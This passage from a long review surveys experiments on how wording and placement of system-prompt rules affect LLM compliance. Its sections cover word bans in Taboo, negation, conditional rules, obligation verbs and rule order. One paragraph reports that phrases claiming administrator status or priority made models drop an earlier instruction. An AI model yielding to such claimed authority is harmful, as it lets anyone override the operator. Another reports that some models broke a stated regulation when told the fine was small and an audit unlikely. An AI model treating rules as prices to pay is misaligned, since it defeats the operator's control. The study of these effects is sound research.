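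Priming may still explain what Cho's agent did, since it occurs in a minority of failures. But a list of praise phrases in a long conversation is very different from one forbidden word in a one-word answer, and Cho did not measure any probabilities.

### How far one small model can be trusted

Rana's results all come from one small model that answered without reasoning first. He did not vary the position of the prohibition, so the study doesn't show whether a prohibition should come early. He compared a prohibition with no rule, so the results also don't show whether a requirement would have worked better.

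Larger models seem to obey simple word bans well. Vasileva tested 15 models, most of them large, and they complied with a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and about 90% of the time on average across prompts with one to twelve rules. These prompts asked for short texts on a topic, which the models could usually write without the banned word, so they are most comparable to Rana's low-pressure prompts, on which Qwen obeyed about 95% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, but Vasileva's figures don't show how large models behave under high pressure.

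Letter bans give some idea of how models handle word bans. The same 15 models avoided a forbidden letter only 47% of the time when that was the only rule. A fairly common letter is hard to avoid in almost any sentence, and models process text as tokens, which makes spelling harder to control. In about 71% of the failures Vasileva examined, the letter appeared in the first fifth of the answer, so most failures did not come from the rule losing its effect as the text grew longer.

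### Three ways to forbid a word in Taboo

In the party game Taboo, one player describes a target word without using a list of forbidden words, usually the most obvious ones for describing it, and the others try to guess the target. The player is under strong pressure to say the forbidden words but can still avoid them. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian Taboo cards to compare ways of forbidding words in two open models, Gemma-3-4b and gpt-oss-20b.

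The simplest way to ban words was to list them in the prompt and tell the model not to use them or any word with the same root. Another was to block the words while the model wrote. One version of this set the probability of matching tokens to zero from the start. Another version let the model finish each word, then went back and made it choose again if the word was forbidden.

The third approach changed the model's internal representations, and Candussio and colleagues tried it only on Gemma. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to find the feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word. At every step, they pushed the activations away from those features. The prompt in this condition did not mention the forbidden words.

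The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules of the game. A description also failed if it contained the target word.

| Method | Gemma-3-4b | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Rule in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked from the start | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words checked and rewritten | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
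| Internal representations altered | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence against the popular account. With no rule, Gemma used a forbidden word exactly as printed on the card in 52.1% of its descriptions. When the prompt named all the words and forbade them, the rate fell to 2.6%. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, it fell from 55.2% to 16%. Any priming from naming the words was far weaker than the effect of forbidding them.

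Reasoning appears to help a great deal, since it raised the same model's compliance with the prompted rule from 72.2% to 97.4%. But some of this gain may come from a penalty on repeated tokens, which only the reasoning runs used. Depending on how the software applied it, the penalty could have discouraged words already in the prompt or the model's reasoning.

Altering the representations was much less effective than giving the instruction, even though the prompt never named the words. The two conditions also differed in how they discouraged the words, so this doesn't show that leaving a word unnamed is harmful. The 55.7% may even overstate how well the alteration worked. In a sample that people read, about 45% of the altered model's descriptions slipped into another language, and a description in English will seldom contain a forbidden Italian word.

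Blocking guarantees that certain tokens won't appear, but it can remove too much. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden too, and blocked 2,171 tokens. Blocking also made gpt-oss-20b more likely to give away the target word, which is why its score with reasoning was lower than with the prompt alone.

The prompted rule may have made the descriptions less useful. People guessed the target from 23% of the descriptions written under a prompted rule, 31% of those from the altered model and 38% of those written with blocking. When people described the words, other people guessed 85% to 95% of them. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes overly cautious and leaves out helpful information. Judging by the percentages, though, prompting and blocking were each tested on only about 60 descriptions,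 so chance could explain the difference between those two methods.

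## Experiments on wording: requirements, prohibitions, conditions and reasons

The Taboo experiment compared a prohibition with no rule, but people who write system prompts have usually already decided to have a rule and only need to word it.

### Early findings on negation

Older models often overlooked the word "not", which is part of the case against prohibitions. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2023) tested models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on nine tasks with negated prompts. Larger models did worse on these prompts, the reverse of the usual pattern. The same was true of InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, and even of models the researchers had trained on negated prompts.

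However, the task in the negated prompts was to give an incorrect or unnatural answer instead of the correct one, not to obey a prohibition. A model that overlooked the negation gave the correct answer and failed. Larger models are better at producing correct answers, which may be why they failed more often. Asking for a wrong answer is also unusual and very different from telling a chatbot not to discuss prices.

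The trend did not hold for later models. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) found that, on questions containing a negation, better models and prompts made accuracy fall at first and then rise as models grew. With the best combinations of model and prompt, it rose throughout. Negation still causes errors, though. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, improved overall accuracy by up to 3.17% with prompts that included a warning or gave the model a persona. Within a family of models, accuracy depended more on how much attention a model gave to negative words than on its size. These tests measure whether a model understands negated statements, which it must do to obey a prohibition, but a model can understand a rule and still break it.

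### One word count in six wordings

Zhan and colleagues tested directly whether models follow instructions, using 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, that required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They stated that requirement in six ways, collected three answers to each version from each of thirteen models, and used a program to count the words. The main results leave out two Gemini models, which wrote about three words whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the researchers extracted the answers.

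In the table, N is the required number. The last two columns average the published rates for individual models. The top three are the models that did best with the positive wording: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Wording | All eleven models | Top three | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% | 67.8% | 42.6% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% | 68.4% | 28.0% |
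| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% | 70.3% | 29.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% | 54.6% | 19.3% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% | 60.2% | 41.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% | 65.9% | 44.2% |

Across all eleven models, "do not" and "never" reduced compliance by about ten points, but the whole loss came from the weaker models. The top three complied as often with either negative wording as with the positive wording, so the usual warning against "never" looks out of date for the best models, at least for this rule.

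Negative words alone don't explain the results either. The last wording contains two negatives and did as well as the positive one. The two wordings that begin with "avoid" require the same thing, but their results differ by 18 points.

All six wordings are effectively requirements, because the model has to produce a certain number of words and can't comply by leaving something out. So the experiment doesn't show how well models obey a true prohibition, such as a ban on a topic.

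### Why some wordings did worse

Zhan and colleagues also tried two longer positive wordings, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the number at the end. They tested these on nine of the models, which is why the original wording has a higher average here than in the first table.

| Wording | Nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
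|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original positive | 54.9% | 80.7% | 59.3% | 49.3% |
| Longer positive | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 34.7% |
| Positive, number last | 36.7% | 35.7% | 60.0% | 21.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% | 83.0% | 44.7% | 5.0% |

Putting the number last lowered compliance by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the worse "avoid" wording did, even though the sentence contains no negative word. Negation therefore can't be the only cause. Claude Opus 4.8's compliance fell by more than half when the number came last but didn't fall with "avoid", while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only with "avoid".

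The researchers conclude that length, the position of the number, and negation all contribute. Position probably does not fully explain the result for the second control. The number is the tenth word in the longer positive wording and the twelfth in the wording that puts it last, yet compliance differs by 11.5 points. In the double negative, the number is the eighth of nine words, and compliance is as high as with the original wording.

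Another possible explanation is that models do best when the target appears as one familiar phrase. Zhan and colleagues tested four more negative wordings, which makes ten on the same eleven models. They divide neatly by how they state the target:

| How the wording states the target | Number of wordings | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly N words" | 3 | 47% to 50% |
| "N words", without "exactly" | 4 | 34% to 41% |
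| N alone, at the end | 3 | 19% to 29% |

The two control wordings fit the pattern too, since the longer one contains "exactly N words" and did better than the one that ends in N alone. But this grouping was not part of the experiment's design, and ten wordings are too few to confirm the pattern. The wordings within each group also differ in other ways.

People had little difficulty with these sentences. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but models complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the positive wording. A writer therefore can't predict how well models will follow a rule just by asking whether a colleague would understand it.

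### When a negative requirement looks like a ban

In a second test, each answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied 77.4% of the time when the instruction was worded positively, 55.3% when it used "do not" and 44.3% when it used "avoid". Most of the additional failures with the negative wordings were answers that left out the keyword. With a seventh model included, the share of such answers rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid".

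GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3% with the negative wording, which the models may have read as a ban on the keyword. Telling a model not to use a word any number of times other than once involves two exclusions, "not" and "other than", and a model that misses the second will avoid the word completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near 90% with every wording, so this mistake also seems to be more common in weaker models.

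Negative wording reduced compliance less when the requirement was easier. For answers of 8 to 12 words, compliance was 89.4% with the positive wording, 85.8% with "do not" and 80.6% with "avoid".

A test of output format appears to reverse the pattern. Zhan and colleagues asked six models for JSON, a data format that programs can read, with certain fields and nothing else. Average compliance was 13.1% with the positive wording, 16.1% with "do not" and 20.6% with "avoid". Four of the six models almost never complied with any wording, and the increase came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% with the positive wording to 55% with "avoid". Without that model, average compliance was 14.3% with the positive wording and 13.7% with "avoid". A negative wording can therefore help a particular model, but this test is weak evidence that format rules in general work better that way.

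The wording "Use no word count except N" changed the models' rankings the most. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 24.0%, and from first place to fifth. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third because its score fell less than its rivals' scores. The best models can follow an ordinary "never", but they can still fail when an instruction is awkwardly worded.

### One coding rule in four styles

The word-count tests used single short answers, whereas Tsuchida and colleagues tested wording in long coding sessions, with the rule in a context file. They ran 86 tasks from 10 software projects three times with each wording style. The rule required a marker comment in every Python function that the agent added or changed, and a session counted as compliant only if all of those functions had the comment.

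The direct version told the agent to add the comment to every Python function it added or modified. The version with a reason explained that an auditing system uses the comment to find functions an agent has touched. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function". The version the researchers call prohibitive began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

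| Model and harness | Direct | With a reason | With a condition | "Never … without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| claude-sonnet-5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The direct version did best or nearly best with three of the four models. The model in the last row hardly ever followed the rule, so we can learn almost nothing about style from its results. For Claude Opus 5, only the conditional version was clearly worse than the direct one. The difference of about seven points between the direct and "never" versions could be due to chance.

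Claude Sonnet 5 followed the direct version about four times as often as the "never" version. The "never" version is really a requirement phrased as a double negative, so this result doesn't prove that models ignore prohibitions. An agent can obey "never edit generated files" by leaving those files alone. To obey the "never" version in the same way, it would have to leave every function alone, which would usually mean not doing the task. Agents didn't do this. Sessions in which an agent changed no function were about as common with the "never" version (74 of 1,032) as with the direct one (72).

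The "never" sentence also contains no instruction to add anything, so the agent has to infer that it should write the comment itself. The other three versions begin the requirement with the verb "add". This may explain why the double negative did so badly here and so well in the word-count test, where "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" still contains the complete positive instruction.

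The strict scoring can enlarge such differences. If every session had five functions and the agent marked each one independently, Claude Sonnet 5's rates of 71.6% and 17.3% would correspond to marking about 94% and 70% of individual functions. But an agent that fails to mark one function probably fails to mark the others in that session too, so the true difference per function may be larger than the difference between those two estimates.

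### Rules with conditions

All three models that showed any effect of style did worse with the conditional version than with the direct version or the one that gave a reason. The condition added no information, because the direct version also applied only to functions the agent added or changed. Rewording "every function you add or modify" as an "if" clause lowered Claude Opus 5's score by about 14 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by about 36.

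Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent can overlook the rule because it first has to judge whether the condition holds. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from the system prompts of 50 real agents, provides some support for this. Its 707 instructions contain about 12 rules each. GPT-4o followed 58.0% of plain rules but only 35.1% of conditional ones, and the other 14 models also followed conditional rules less often. The scores exclude conditional rules whose condition didn't hold.

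The conditional rules in that test were different from the plain ones and may have been harder for other reasons. To check, the researchers took the conditional rules that four of the models had broken, removed the conditions, and tried again. The models then followed more than 30% of them. The researchers attribute the original failures on those rules to misjudging the condition. But the models might have followed some of them after any rewording, and the researchers didn't test a rewording that kept the condition. In most of the other cases, the model broke the rule even without the condition, so the condition was not the main problem.

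Many rules need a condition. A chatbot that asked for an order number in every conversation would annoy people who only wanted the opening hours. Removing a necessary condition would make the model follow the wrong rule more often. The evidence is against unnecessary conditions, and a writer can often build a condition into the rule itself, as in "every function you change". OpenAI's advice to state the conditions for acting in matters of judgment is therefore compatible with these results, although conditional rules deserve more testing than plain ones.

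None of the 15 models tested in *AGENTIF* is current. The test of Claude Opus 5 is better evidence that the problem persists, but it covers only one sentence.

### Must, should and recommends

Another choice is how strongly to state an obligation. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant that was supposed to keep costs down. The system prompt described an environmental regulation, and the user asked which of five suppliers to choose for printer toner. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200 and took seven days, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and took two days.

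The models chose a certified supplier at most 8% of the time when the prompt included no regulation. The researchers then varied the verb describing what the regulation did and ran each version 25 times per model. The table gives the results for prompts that mentioned no fine. The averages are calculated from the published rates for individual models.

| Verb | Average of 12 models | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
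|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| requires | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mandates | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| must use | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| should use | 93% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| expects | 93% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| recommends | 67% | 100% | 78% | 46% | 8% |
| encourages | 59% | 100% | 78% | 40% | 0% |

The main drop comes between "expects" and "recommends". Above that point, stronger verbs make little difference, and the small gap between "must use" and "should use" comes from a few models. With 25 trials, the result for a single model and verb is uncertain by around ten points in either direction, but Grok's fall from 100% to 8% is far too large to be chance.

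This drop does not show disobedience, because a recommendation leaves room for exceptions, and a supplier that costs half as much and delivers sooner is a sensible reason to make one. GPT-OSS-120B treated a recommendation exactly like a requirement, which was arguably a less accurate interpretation. Writers should use a verb of obligation when something is obligatory, since a model may take a polite "we recommend" as permission. Changing "should" to "MUST" gains very little.

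Models also comply less often when a prompt only mentions a rule than when it states the rule as a requirement. When the prompt required purchases to use certified suppliers, the models complied 98% of the time on average. When it mentioned only that the state had passed a regulation on such purchases and that the legal department wanted people to be aware of it, average compliance was 70%. Grok's compliance fell from 100% to 60%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 100% to 32%.

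### Reasons and penalties

Many guides advise giving a reason with each rule. For example, *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, recommends following a ban on sharing user data with the explanation that unauthorized sharing violates privacy and regulatory requirements. The proposal bases this advice on research into how people comply with rules at work. It also recommends phrasing rules positively where possible.

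In the coding experiment, adding a reason to the rule had no consistent effect. It made no difference to Claude Opus 5, lowered Claude Sonnet 5's compliance from 71.6% to 49.4%, and raised gpt-oss-120b's from 6.7% to 20.4%. The experiment tested only one reason for one rule, and adding it made the sentence longer. A different reason might have worked better.

The rule was also a poor test of Anthropic's argument that a reason helps a model generalize. A rule about a fixed marker comment already covers every case, so the model has nothing to generalize. A reason could still help with a rule that has unforeseen cases, but neither experiment measured that.

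Some reasons can lead a model to weigh a rule against other goals. Okamoto and colleagues told models the penalty for breaking a regulation and the chance of an audit. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated only the requirement. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100%. Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern, with compliance falling to 48%. Five of the twelve models complied every time, with or without the small fine.

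The certified supplier cost $2,400 more, so paying an unlikely fine of the same amount was cheaper on average. The models that changed their answer appear to have treated the fine as a price. An operator can cause the same problem by justifying a rule with consequences that sound mild. Leaving out a small penalty is safer, as is giving a reason that doesn't make breaking the rule look worthwhile.

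### Emphasis, authority and urgency

Blunt prompts often use emphasis as well as prohibitions. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 short introductory phrases on five open models. Each prompt contained two contradictory instructions, with the phrase placed before the second. For example, one instruction was to argue that remote work raises productivity, and the other was to argue that it lowers productivity. Without a phrase, the models tried to follow both instructions 75% to 97% of the time.

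The most effective phrases were claims of administrator status, orders to focus only on this task, and statements that the user had earned a favour. With the ten most effective phrases, models followed only the second instruction in 74% to 85% of cases. Phrases about what other assistants do, or about hypothetical situations, had the least effect. Nonsense text of similar length also changed the answers, but meaningful phrases had a consistently larger effect.

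These results make it more plausible that the claim of priority in Wahi's second override helped repair his prompt. They don't show that emphasis helps when nothing conflicts with the rule, and emphasis may have little effect in that case.

Strong language in the system prompt also has limits, and a general order to obey the law is no substitute for a direct statement of the relevant rule. In another of Okamoto and colleagues' tests, a user said that the order was urgent and that the certified suppliers were too slow. When the regulation carried only a small fine and the prompt described it without a command, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. The researchers then told the assistant that it "must follow all applicable laws and regulations" regardless of the user's request. Only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely, and three models still never complied.

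Urgency may also make a model's work worse. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) framed coding requests with eight tactics that people use to influence colleagues. They collected about 180,000 answers from five open models on two coding benchmarks. Prompts that applied pressure were associated with less correct and less secure code. The researchers measured code quality, not obedience to a separate rule, and a demand for speed differs from a firm "never". Still, the result is a reason not to add urgency to a prompt just for effect.

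### What plain terms should mean

The experiments support writing a requirement as a short command that names the action and states the target early, in one familiar phrase. The evidence for keeping the sentence short and the target early comes mainly from one word-count rule, and neither made a difference for some models. The evidence for naming the required action and leaving out needless conditions is slightly stronger because it includes long coding tasks and a current leading model.

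For the refund rule from the start, an operator who wants the model to ask for the order number should write "Ask for the order number before you promise a refund", which begins with the action. "Never promise a refund without asking for the order number" sounds firmer, but it has the same structure as the sentence that Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed only 17.3% of the time.

None of these experiments compares a true prohibition with a positive equivalent. A fair comparison needs two rules that accept exactly the same answers, such as "Do not use capital letters" and "Write only in lower-case letters", and a baseline without either rule. The result might also depend on semantic pressure, the pull toward the forbidden output that Rana measured. Until someone runs such a test on current models, there is no good reason to turn "Never reveal another customer's address" into a longer positive sentence.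 The prohibition names the forbidden action directly and has no condition or second negative for a model to miss.

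## Experiments on where a rule is placed

The usual argument for putting important rules first comes from research on finding facts. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models long inputs, such as a set of documents, and asked questions that only one item in the input could answer. According to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models did best when that item was at the beginning or end of the input, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. Even if this pattern applied to rules, it would favour the end of a prompt as much as the beginning.

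The pattern is also weaker in newer models, at least for inputs of moderate length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models about facts placed a tenth, half and nine tenths of the way through a text. On texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, the models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, so position can't have made much difference.

Obeying a standing rule differs from finding a fact in three ways. A question about a star's diameter identifies the fact to find, but a request to build a web page doesn't mention the rule that every function needs a marker comment. The model needs a fact only once but may have to apply a rule in every sentence or function it writes. Finally, all the rules in a list apply together, while a search for a fact has one target among a lot of irrelevant text.

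"Position" can also mean several things. A rule has a place in a list or file, it can be in the system prompt or the user's message, and it can be near or far from the part of the answer it governs. (The place of a word within the rule's own sentence, which mattered in the word-count tests, is a separate question.)

### Hard rules first

*Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reordering a list of rules changes how many of them a model follows. It paired each of 200 tasks, such as writing a story, with ten different sets of seven rules, and arranged every set in twelve orders, for a total of 24,000 prompts. A second test used nine rules per prompt. IFEval's checking programs scored the answers.

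To compare orders, the researchers ranked the types of rule by how often models broke them. They then calculated an index for each order:

CDDI = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A pair of rules is concordant if the harder one comes first and discordant if the easier one does. Seven rules form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. If the list runs from hardest to easiest, all 21 are concordant and the index is 1. Swapping two neighbouring rules in that list makes only that pair discordant, so the index falls to (20 − 1)/21 ≈ 0.90. A list that runs from easiest to hardest has an index of −1.

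The index describes the order of a whole list, not the place of any one rule, so a list with a fairly high index can still have its hardest rule at the end. For example, moving the hardest rule from first place to last reverses six of the 21 pairs and gives an index of (15 − 6)/21 ≈ 0.43.

The table gives the share of rules that Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, followed at the two extremes. In one version of the test, the model received all seven rules at once. In the other, the user stated the task and then added one rule per message, and only the final answer counted. The table lists the types of rules from hardest to easiest.

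| Type of rule | All at once, easy first | All at once, hard first | One per message, easy first | One per message, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language of the answer | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% | 57.8% | 85.1% |
| Upper or lower case | 49.6% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
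| Start and end of the answer | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Content, such as a postscript | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |
| All types | 53.3% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% |

With all the rules in one prompt, putting the hard ones first raised compliance by nearly eight points. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because three different sets of orders with the same index gave results within 1.5 points of each other. But the model still satisfied every rule in a prompt only 2.0% of the time with the easy rules first and 3.5% with the hard rules first.

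The punctuation type contains only one rule, a prohibition on commas, and compliance with it more than doubled when hard rules came first. This is the most direct evidence that a prohibition can benefit from an early position. However, the rule about the answer's language is a requirement, and it gained even more, so the benefit isn't specific to prohibitions. Part of the comma rule's gain might also be indirect. Chinese and Arabic have their own comma characters, which a check for the Western comma would miss, so in prompts with both rules, obeying the language rule could have helped the model pass the comma check.

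Much of the single-prompt result looks like ordinary primacy. In the hard-first order, the language and comma rules move towards the front and gain 30 to 39 points, while the start, end and content rules move towards the back and lose 5 to 7. Primacy alone doesn't explain the results for the case and length rules. The case rules are among the easier ones, so they tend to move back, but they gain about ten points. The length rules are the hardest and move furthest forward, but their results barely change.

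When each message gave one rule, models often followed the later rules better. Llama 3 8B followed 17% of content rules when they came in the first messages and 87% when they came in the last. Compliance with length rules also fell when they came first. Putting the hard rules first therefore helped both in a single prompt and over several messages, but partly for opposite reasons. In a single prompt, it moved some hard rules to the early positions, where they were more likely to be followed, while over several messages it put the easy rules last, where the model was less likely to drop them when rewriting its answer.

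Zeng and colleagues also estimated how strongly each rule influenced Llama 3 8B's answers. The rules had the most influence in total in the hard-first order, and when the model followed a type of rule less often, that type also had less influence. In a random order, rules had similar influence at every position, including the middle of the list. These estimates fit the compliance results, but they don't show why the order changes a rule's influence.

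The other five models tested also came out in 2024 or earlier. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance varied by about five points depending on the order of the rules. The larger Llama 3 70B complied clearly better with hard rules first only when the list grew to nine rules.

### Models that favour opposite ends

Models differ in whether they follow earlier or later rules more often. Purpura and colleagues gave seven models between one and twenty rules for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, with each kind of rule spread fairly evenly over the positions. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B complied more often with rules near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied more often with those near the end. Purpura and colleagues suggest that model architecture may explain the difference, but they could not check this because the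 developers of Claude and Gemini don't publish architectural details.

These rates probably exaggerate primacy. The rate for position 1 includes every prompt, even those with only one or two rules, while the rate for position 19 includes only prompts with 19 or 20. Most models did worse on lists of more than 15 rules, so late positions would look worse even if position had no effect. This makes the early preference of four models less certain, and it strengthens the evidence for the late preference of Claude, Gemini and Mixtral, which appeared despite this bias.

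Claude and Gemini also did very well on the nineteenth rule and much worse on the twentieth. Only prompts with exactly twenty rules have a twentieth rule, and there were about 200 of these among the 4,000 prompts, so it would be unwise to design a prompt around this difference.

Position bias also differed among older models. In a study by Li and colleagues that Kutomanov describes, models had to write a text containing between 3 and 20 given words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B more often included words from early in the list, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B more often included words from near the end. Yet Llama 3 8B did better on Zeng's language and comma rules when they came early, so one model's bias can depend on the kind of rule.

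The largest recent test found almost no effect of position. Vasileva shuffled the order of up to twelve rules in each prompt and measured the correlation between a rule's position and whether the model followed it. The average absolute correlation was 0.029, and a correlation that small accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in compliance. Using absolute values prevented early and late preferences from cancelling each other out, but a correlation can still miss a pattern in which models follow rules at both ends of a list more often than those in the middle.

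Position may matter more when two rules conflict, since the model has to break one of them. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting rules. Wahi concluded the opposite after rewording an override and moving it to the top of a prompt. The *ConInstruct* result makes it more likely that the override's new wording, rather than its new position, fixed that prompt.

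### Hundreds of keywords at once

Most prompts in these tests had no more than twenty rules. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested up to 500. In their test, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes a list of exact words, with one instruction per word. They ran 20 models five times at each list length, and even the best model included only about 68% of the words when there were 500.

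The researchers measured primacy by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio of 2 means the model broke late rules twice as often as early ones. The ratios usually peaked at around 150 to 200 rules and fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models on much longer lists. They conclude that placing important rules early may help but becomes less effective on extremely long lists.

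The ratio is a misleading guide to that decision, because it has to shrink as errors become common. If a model misses half of the early words, the ratio can't exceed 2 even if it misses every late word. What matters to a writer is how many percentage points a rule gains by moving forward. We can estimate this from the published ratios by assuming that the error rate in the middle third lies halfway between the other two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results are:

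| Rules in the list | Words included | Error ratio | Estimated compliance, first third | Estimated compliance, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.8% | 2.67 | 97% | 92% |
| 250 | 72.9% | 1.77 | 80% | 65% |
| 500 | 52.7% | 1.39 | 60% | 45% |

The ratio falls by nearly half, but the advantage of an early position grows from about 5 points to 15 and then stays there. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the advantage grows from about 8 points at 250 rules to 17 at 500. So for these models, early placement helped at least as much on the longest lists as on moderately long ones.

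The apparent lack of bias on short lists mostly reflects how few errors the models made, so the ratios there contain almost no information. With 50 rules, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only one error across five runs. It was not in the last third of the list, so the published ratio is zero.

These numbers are also out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, repeated the test with newer models in May 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). The newer models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Arize didn't test position, but a model that includes every word can't be biased towards one end of the list, so the bias towards earlier keywords at 150 to 200 keywords has disappeared for these models. It may return on much longer lists.

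Including a word is an easy requirement, so these results don't show that a system prompt can safely hold 5,000 rules regardless of their kind. On Vasileva's harder mixture, GPT-5.5 followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. IFScale also contains no prohibitions, which a single violation breaks permanently, whereas a model can add a missing keyword at any point in a report.

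### System prompt or user message

Eliav tested whether rules work better in the system prompt or in the user's message. Each prompt asked for a short essay and contained between 10 and 160 rules. Five were always present: a word range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words.

The table's middle columns give the share of essays that satisfied every rule. The last column gives the change in the share of individual rules followed when all 160 rules moved from the system prompt to the user's message.

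| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Effect of the user's message, 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | no clear difference |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | −8.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | −1.8 points |

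For most of the models, the share of essays that followed every rule dropped most steeply between 20 and 40 rules, and at 80 rules it was close to zero. Scoring essays this way makes the decline look worse than it is. If failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% at 40 rules would correspond to following each rule about 96.5% of the time. At that rate, only 6% of essays with 80 rules would follow them all.

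Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. The move hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash most. Its compliance began to collapse at about 82 rules in the system prompt but at about 46 in the user's message.

This experiment mainly changed the markers that indicate who wrote the rules, rather than how early the rules appeared. When the rules were in the user's message, they came before the essay request and the system prompt was empty, so the model received them first either way. Developers train models to treat the operator's text and the user's text differently, which may be why the effect varies so much between models.

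Formatting mattered less for most of the models. Eliav wrote the same rules as a markdown list, plain lines, continuous prose and a table. Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text, and Qwen 35B did slightly better without it, by up to 4.8 points. The exception was again Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose compliance with 40 rules was 18 points lower when they were in prose than when they were on plain lines. In many of those failures, the answer contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of the model's private checking of the rules. Turning a list into paragraphs could therefore cause failures in one model but not in another.

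### One rule at five positions in a file

McMillan's test of position is the cleanest, because he moved only the rule requiring marker comments and kept the rest of the file fixed. For this test he ran 50 sessions at each position, out of 1,650 in total, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a 250-line CLAUDE.md file.

| Line of the rule | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

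Compliance was highest when the rule came first and lowest when it came last, but the differences were small compared with the variation between sessions. McMillan's statistical test gave p = 0.83, meaning that if position had no effect, differences at least this large would appear in 83% of such experiments. There was also no sign of a dip in the middle positions.

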